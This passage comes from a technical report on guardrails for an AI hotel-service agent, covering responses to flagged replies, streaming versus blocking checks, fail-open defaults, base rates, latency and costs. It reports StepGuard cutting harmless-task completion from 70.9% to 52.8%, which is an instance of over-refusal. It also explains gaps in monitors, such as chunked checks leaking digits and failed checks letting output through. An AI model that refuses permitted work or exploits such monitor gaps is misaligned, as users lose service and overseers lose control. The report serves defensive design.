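| Improper disclosure | Fine-tuned leak detector | 82.1% agreement with human labels | No direct evidence | People often disagree about the labels |
| Scope violations | Prompted judge with a list of permitted behaviour | 95.9% on PAGE | Rated high on new agents, without figures | Can miss hallucinations and leaks within the agent's job |
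| Scope violations | Fine-tuned classifier | No direct evidence (rated medium, without figures) | Worse on new agents, without figures | Needs retraining when the agent's job changes |

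## Speed, cost and what happens after an alarm

When a guardrail flags the hotel agent's reply, the guest is still waiting for an answer. By default, OpenAI's guardrail software blocks the output and returns an error, but developers can turn this off and handle the alarm in their own code. An error message does little to help a guest who asked about a refund, and most faults have a better remedy.

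### Matching the response to the fault

| Fault | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another guest's phone number in a useful reply | Mask the number | The guest can still use the rest |
| A confidential document | Block the reply and alert staff | Little would remain after masking |
| A wrong refund amount | Rewrite the reply and recheck it | The records contain the right amount |
| A tool call with an invented date | Ask the guest | Only the guest knows the date |
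| An unsupported remark that the station is ten minutes away | Add a warning or delete the remark | It may be true, and little depends on it |
| A refund with no entry in the log | Send the case to a person | The records can't settle it |

AWS lets developers choose between blocking and masking personal data. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample policy that blocks any reply containing a phone number or email address. That may suit the guide's fictional private equity firm, but it would stop a hotel's agent from giving guests the reception's number. With the blocking setting turned off, the same check only masks what it finds.

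Masking only works on text that software can edit. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes an integration with AWS's checks that can't rewrite attached documents, so a policy that would mask something in a document blocks the whole request instead. Masking also can't fix a one-word leak. If a caller asks whether Anna Berg is staying at the hotel and the agent answers "Yes", the guardrail has to replace the whole reply. The hotel should give the same fixed answer about people who aren't staying there, or callers could learn that a refusal means yes.

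Rewriting suits errors that the hotel's records can correct. Portkey, which sells software for routing requests to AI models, suggests resending the request with a changed prompt or switching to another model. The new prompt should identify the error, since the agent in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's test recovered more often when the error message identified the invented argument.

The rewritten reply needs its own check, and a pass means less than it did the first time. Let q be the probability that a rewrite is still faulty, r the check's recall and a its false alarm rate. Then

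P(faulty, given a pass) = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

Suppose half of the agent's rewrites still get the refund wrong, and the check has a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.24. About 12% of the rewrites that pass are then faulty. If only 2% of first drafts are faulty, about 0.3% of the first drafts that pass are faulty. The hotel should therefore allow one or two attempts and then hand the case to staff. For a refund, code could insert the amount from the payment record.

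If a check fails because a detail is missing, the agent can ask the guest for it. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes tool checks that reject a call but let the agent continue by default, so the agent could then ask for the date. But the guest can't consent to disclosing someone else's number.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect the hotel, just as a link to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada. With a specific warning, such as "I couldn't confirm the walking time", the guest at least knows what to check.

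A person should handle cases that the records can't settle and actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's agent software can pause before a sensitive tool call until someone approves or rejects it, which would suit refunds above a set amount. This only works if someone is on duty, so a guest who writes at three in the morning may have to wait, and the agent should tell them that.

### Before delivery or alongside it

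A check on a tool call has to finish before the call runs. Messages between agents may go unchecked. In OpenAI's agent software, for example, output checks run only on the last agent in a workflow, so the hotel would need a separate check on what its first agent tells the accounts agent.

Developers have more choice about when to check replies. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the default is to finish every check before the user sees anything. The alternative is streaming, which shows the reply as the model writes it, while the output checks are still running. Forbidden text may then appear briefly before a check stops it, as OpenAI warns, and even a brief appearance is enough to expose a phone number.

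Streaming shortens the wait for the first output. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it.

A compromise is to check the reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains how NeMo Guardrails does this. The software collects 200 tokens, checks them, and carries the last 50 over to the next check so it can read sentences that cross the boundary. By default, the user receives each piece before the check runs, and developers must change a setting to run the check first.

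Even with that setting, checking the output in pieces can leak part of a phone number. Suppose one piece ends with "020 7946" and the next begins with "0123". The first check finds no complete number and releases the piece. The next check includes the overlap, so it detects the number and stops the stream, but the guest has already received seven of the digits.

Claims can also be split across pieces. If a piece ends with "You can cancel free of charge", the 48-hour condition may follow in the next piece. A strict check would flag the reply even if the condition followed, and a lenient one would release a false promise if it didn't. A claim may also refer to a booking that the agent named 150 tokens earlier, outside the overlap.

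Splitting a reply into smaller pieces gets text to the guest sooner but requires more checks. A 600-token reply needs three checks with 200-token pieces and 12 with 50-token pieces, and an evidence-grounded check has to read the hotel's documents every time.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each piece of a reply until the check finishes. The faster mode sends pieces immediately but can't mask sensitive information. LiteLLM by default holds the entire reply until it passes a single scan, then sends it all at once. This gives up the benefit of streaming but avoids the problems of checking a reply in pieces, and the hotel should probably do the same. A model that writes 100 tokens a second finishes a 200-token reply in two seconds, so the guest loses little by waiting.

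### When the check itself fails

A check can fail because of a network fault, a wrong setting or a model that returns text the software can't read. In such cases, OpenAI's default mode, which it calls "fail-safe", lets the output through. A strict mode raises an error instead.

When OpenAI's hallucination check lets a reply through because of malformed output, the result contains a negative verdict, a confidence of 0 and an error message. If the hotel logs only the verdict, the reply will look as if it had passed. The hotel should also log the error message and test whether strict mode covers this case.

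WSO2's software for managing traffic between applications has an optional setting that lets requests and responses through when AWS's checking service is unavailable. Making it optional is sensible because the operator then has to choose it.

In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1-mini finished 95% of its checks within 43 seconds. If the hotel stopped waiting after 43 seconds and sent the remaining replies unchecked, a check with 90% recall would catch about 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of faults. It would catch fewer if the slowest checks were on the longest replies, which have more room for errors.

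The hotel can set a different rule for each kind of output. If the check on a refund or on personal data fails, the harness should hold the output. If the check on a remark about breakfast fails, the reply could go out with a warning. Some checks, such as comparing phone numbers with the guest list, can also keep running during an outage because they need no outside model.

### When faults are rare

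OpenAI's test contained equal numbers of faulty and sound statements, which is far from normal traffic. At a recall of 0.90, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.789, so its false alarm rate was

a = 0.90 × (1 − 0.789) / 0.789 ≈ 0.24

If 2% of the hotel's replies are faulty and both rates stay the same, 1,000 replies include 20 faulty ones and 980 sound ones. The check catches 0.90 × 20 = 18 faulty replies and wrongly flags 0.24 × 980 ≈ 236 sound ones, using the unrounded rate. Its precision is therefore

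18 / (18 + 236) ≈ 0.07

| Share of replies that are faulty | Faults caught per 1,000 replies | False alarms per 1,000 replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 120 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 217 | 29% |
| 2% | 18 | 236 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 239 | 2% |

At 2%, staff would see 13 false alarms for each real one, and they might well start approving replies without reading them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms only modestly. OpenAI suggests moving it from 0.7 towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline alarms. At a recall of 0.80, GPT-4.1-mini's precision in the test rose only to 0.806, which implies a false alarm rate of about 19%. The hotel would catch 16 faults instead of 18 and have 189 false alarms instead of 236, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.018 / 0.98, or about 1.8%.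 That requires a better check, better evidence or a second check on the flagged replies.

The threshold has even less effect with some models. GPT-4.1's precision stayed at 0.785 at recalls of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The model probably gave most of the statements it flagged nearly the same confidence, so no threshold could separate them.

*Building Governed AI Agents* recommends roughly equal numbers of faulty and sound examples in a test set. This works well for measuring recall without labelling thousands of sound replies, but not for measuring precision. The guide also describes a program that adjusts thresholds when precision or recall is too low on the test set. With a balanced set, such a program could accept a threshold that has 79% precision in the test but only 7% on the hotel's traffic. The hotel can still use a balanced set if it calculates precision from the recall, the false alarm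 rate and the share of faults in its own traffic.

The set also has to be large enough. In the guide's demonstration, the personal-data check caught all four messages with personal data and passed all 17 without any. A check that catches only 60% of such messages would still catch all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

### How much time checks add

*Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports the effects of adding NVIDIA's own checks one at a time to a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 70B. Jailbreak detection looks for attempts to get a model to break its rules.

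| Checks | Average time | 95% finished within | Tokens per second | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content safety | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.7 | 98.9% |

The content-safety layer added the most time, partly because it checked both the user's message and the reply, while the other two layers checked only the user's message. These figures come from the vendor, NVIDIA, and are based on 215 in-house interactions. None of the checks tests for hallucinations. NVIDIA doesn't give a false alarm rate, so we can't tell from the rise to 98.9% how many legitimate requests the full set of checks refused.

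Guardrail checks can delay an agent several times per task. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a fine-tuned 4B model that checks each tool call before it runs. The model took 0.60 seconds per call and wrote an average of 196 tokens. With 4.22 calls per task, the checks took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of total task time. Two rival guards took about 0.9 seconds per call.

StepGuard mainly checks for attacks and harmful actions, so these results are relevant here only for the delay and lost work a guard can cause. The lost work may matter more than the delay. On AgentHarm, one of three benchmarks, the agent completed 70.9% of harmless tasks without a guard and 52.8% with StepGuard. On AgentDojo, the agent's success rate on harmless tasks hardly changed.

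A check's speed depends heavily on how much it writes and whether it searches. The Latent Critic, which outputs only a short verdict, added less than 10 milliseconds per call, and Uber's chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds. OpenAI's hallucination check with GPT-4.1-mini, which searches a document store, took about 7 seconds. OpenAI found that leaving out the written explanation cut the median time by 40% on average, with no loss of accuracy. The hotel could turn explanations off in live use and keep them for debugging.

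### What checks cost to run

The table uses US prices from August 2026, taken from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, which covers the company's service for renting AI models and checks. It assumes replies of up to 1,000 characters and a total of 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) for the reply, the question and the evidence. It also assumes that a judge receives another 500 tokens of instructions and outputs a 150-token verdict.

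| Check | Price | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for personal data | Free | $0 |
| Personal-data detector | $0.10 per 1,000 units of text | $0.10 |
| Small open judge, GPT OSS Safeguard 20B | $0.07 per million tokens read, $0.20 written | $0.24 |
| Small commercial judge, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 read, $1.32 written | $0.86 |
| AWS's grounding check | $0.10 per 1,000 units of text | $1.00 |
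| Large commercial judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.50 read, $33 written | $21.45 |
| Five searches of the hotel's documents per reply | $1 per 1,000 searches | $5.00 |
| Five web searches per reply | $12 per 1,000 searches | $60.00 |

A unit of text is up to 1,000 characters, and the grounding check charges for the evidence as well as the reply. Searches can cost more than judging. The searches needed to check five claims separately against the hotel's documents cost almost six times as much as one verdict from Luna. Having the judge write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add $1.32 per 1,000 replies with Luna and $33 with Sol.

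The hotel could instead run its own fine-tuned detector. AWS hosts a customer's model for $0.05718 per unit per minute, and a typical 8B model needs two units, which comes to $6.86 an hour. At that price, the detector is cheaper than Luna only above about 8,000 replies an hour, and cheaper than Sol above about 320.

A small hotel that sent 1,000 replies a day, evenly spread, would keep the detector running all day at a cost of $165, compared with 86 cents for Luna. AWS shuts down a model after five idle minutes, but restarting it can take tens of seconds, and the hotel would pay for at least five minutes, or 57 cents, each time.

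Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) say in *Fence* that small fine-tuned guards cost less than prompted models, but they report no measured prices or response times. Their guard has only 1 billion parameters, so it should cost less to host than an 8-billion-parameter model. A company with spare hardware would also pay less. A bank may want its own detector mainly to keep customers' data on its premises.

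### Labels, retraining and keeping evidence current

*Fence* gives better evidence about how much data and hardware training requires. The JPMorgan Chase team trained Gemma-3-1B to detect off-topic questions and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Training took only 500 examples for one task and 1,000 for the other, and ran on a single Tesla T4, a modest GPU. Half of the examples were harmless messages from real use. Language models wrote the off-topic questions and injections, so nobody had to collect them.

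One model wrote the bad examples, and another tried to tell them from real messages. A program then used the second model's reasons to improve the first model's prompt, to make the examples more realistic. For prompt injections, the trained guard's F1, averaged over sound and faulty inputs, was 0.92, compared with 0.73 for a prompted GPT-5.2. For off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. Neither test involves hallucinations or leaks, so the results show that training a guard can be cheap but not that the guard would catch a wrong refund.

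Real examples of faults in the hotel's own replies cost more to collect. Suppose an employee earning $24 an hour takes five minutes to check a reply, so each label costs $2. If 2% of replies are faulty, the hotel has to check about 5,000 to find 100 faults, which would cost $10,000. Labelling only replies that an existing check has flagged would find 100 faults in about 1,400 replies, for $2,800, but would leave out the errors that check misses. AWS charges another $0.21 per completed task for its human evaluation service, even when the customer supplies the workers.

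The computing is cheap by comparison. AWS charges $80 an hour for one kind of fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, so ten hours would cost $800. The hotel would have to retrain a detector when its agent starts doing a different job, but a policy change shouldn't require retraining an evidence-grounded detector, because it receives the new policy as part of its input.

A manager has to keep that policy up to date by removing old documents, adding missing rules and rerunning the tests. The manager's time costs more than the storage. AWS charges $5 per gigabyte a month for a searchable store, and a hotel's policies probably take up far less than a gigabyte.

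### Expected cost and staged checks

Let π be the share of replies that are faulty, r the check's recall and a its false alarm rate. The expected cost per reply is

cost = C + π(1 − r)M + (1 − π)aF + [πr + (1 − π)a]H

C is the cost of running the check, M the cost of a missed fault, F the cost of delaying a sound reply and H the cost of reviewing one alarm. The formula optimistically assumes that a person reviews every alarm and corrects every fault.

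Suppose a missed fault costs the hotel $30, a delayed reply $0.50 and reviewing an alarm $2, and 2% of replies are faulty. Without a check, the faults in 1,000 replies cost 20 × $30 = $600. A check with the error rates from OpenAI's test and Luna's price brings the total to $687, so the hotel would be better off without it. Running the check costs less than a dollar, but reviewing 254 alarms costs $508. The check would save money only if a missed fault cost more than about $35.

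These costs also suggest a threshold. If p is the probability that a particular reply is faulty, passing it costs pM on average and raising an alarm costs H + (1 − p)F. The alarm is worthwhile if

p > (H + F) / (M + F) = 2.50 / 30.50 ≈ 0.08

This looks far below OpenAI's starting point of 0.7, but a confidence score from a balanced test overstates the probability in live traffic:

live odds = test odds × π / (1 − π)

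A live probability of 0.08 corresponds to a test confidence of about 0.81. The conversion works only if the scores are well calibrated, so the hotel would have to test whether, for example, about 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 are faulty.

A staged check can reduce the number of reviews by having a cheap check handle the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a stronger check. Lakara and colleagues similarly suggest sending ambiguous cases to larger models or people. In this invented example, Luna is the cheap check and Sol is the stronger one.

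| Luna's verdict | Faulty replies | Sound replies | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sound | 1 | 776 | Deliver |
| Uncertain | 15 | 200 | Sol flags 12 of the faulty replies and 20 of the sound ones |
| Clearly faulty | 4 | 4 | Send to staff |

Staff receive 40 alarms, of which 16 are correct, so precision is 40%. Four faults get through. For comparison, suppose Sol checked all 1,000 replies, judged the uncertain ones the same way and made no mistakes on the rest. The costs per 1,000 replies would be as follows.

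| Arrangement | Running checks | Missed faults | Delayed sound replies | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $600 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| One check with OpenAI's error rates | $1 | $60 | $118 | $508 | $687 |
| Luna, then Sol for uncertain replies | $5 | $120 | $12 | $80 | $217 |
| Sol for every reply | $21 | $90 | $10 | $74 | $195 |

Both arrangements with Sol cost far less than the single check, mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. Staging saves $16 in model fees but loses $30 on the one fault that Luna wrongly clears, so using Sol for everything is slightly cheaper. If Sol also ran five web searches per reply, its price would rise to about $81 per 1,000 replies, and staging would be $25 cheaper overall. Staging also saves time, because 777 of the 1,000 replies go out after Luna's check alone.
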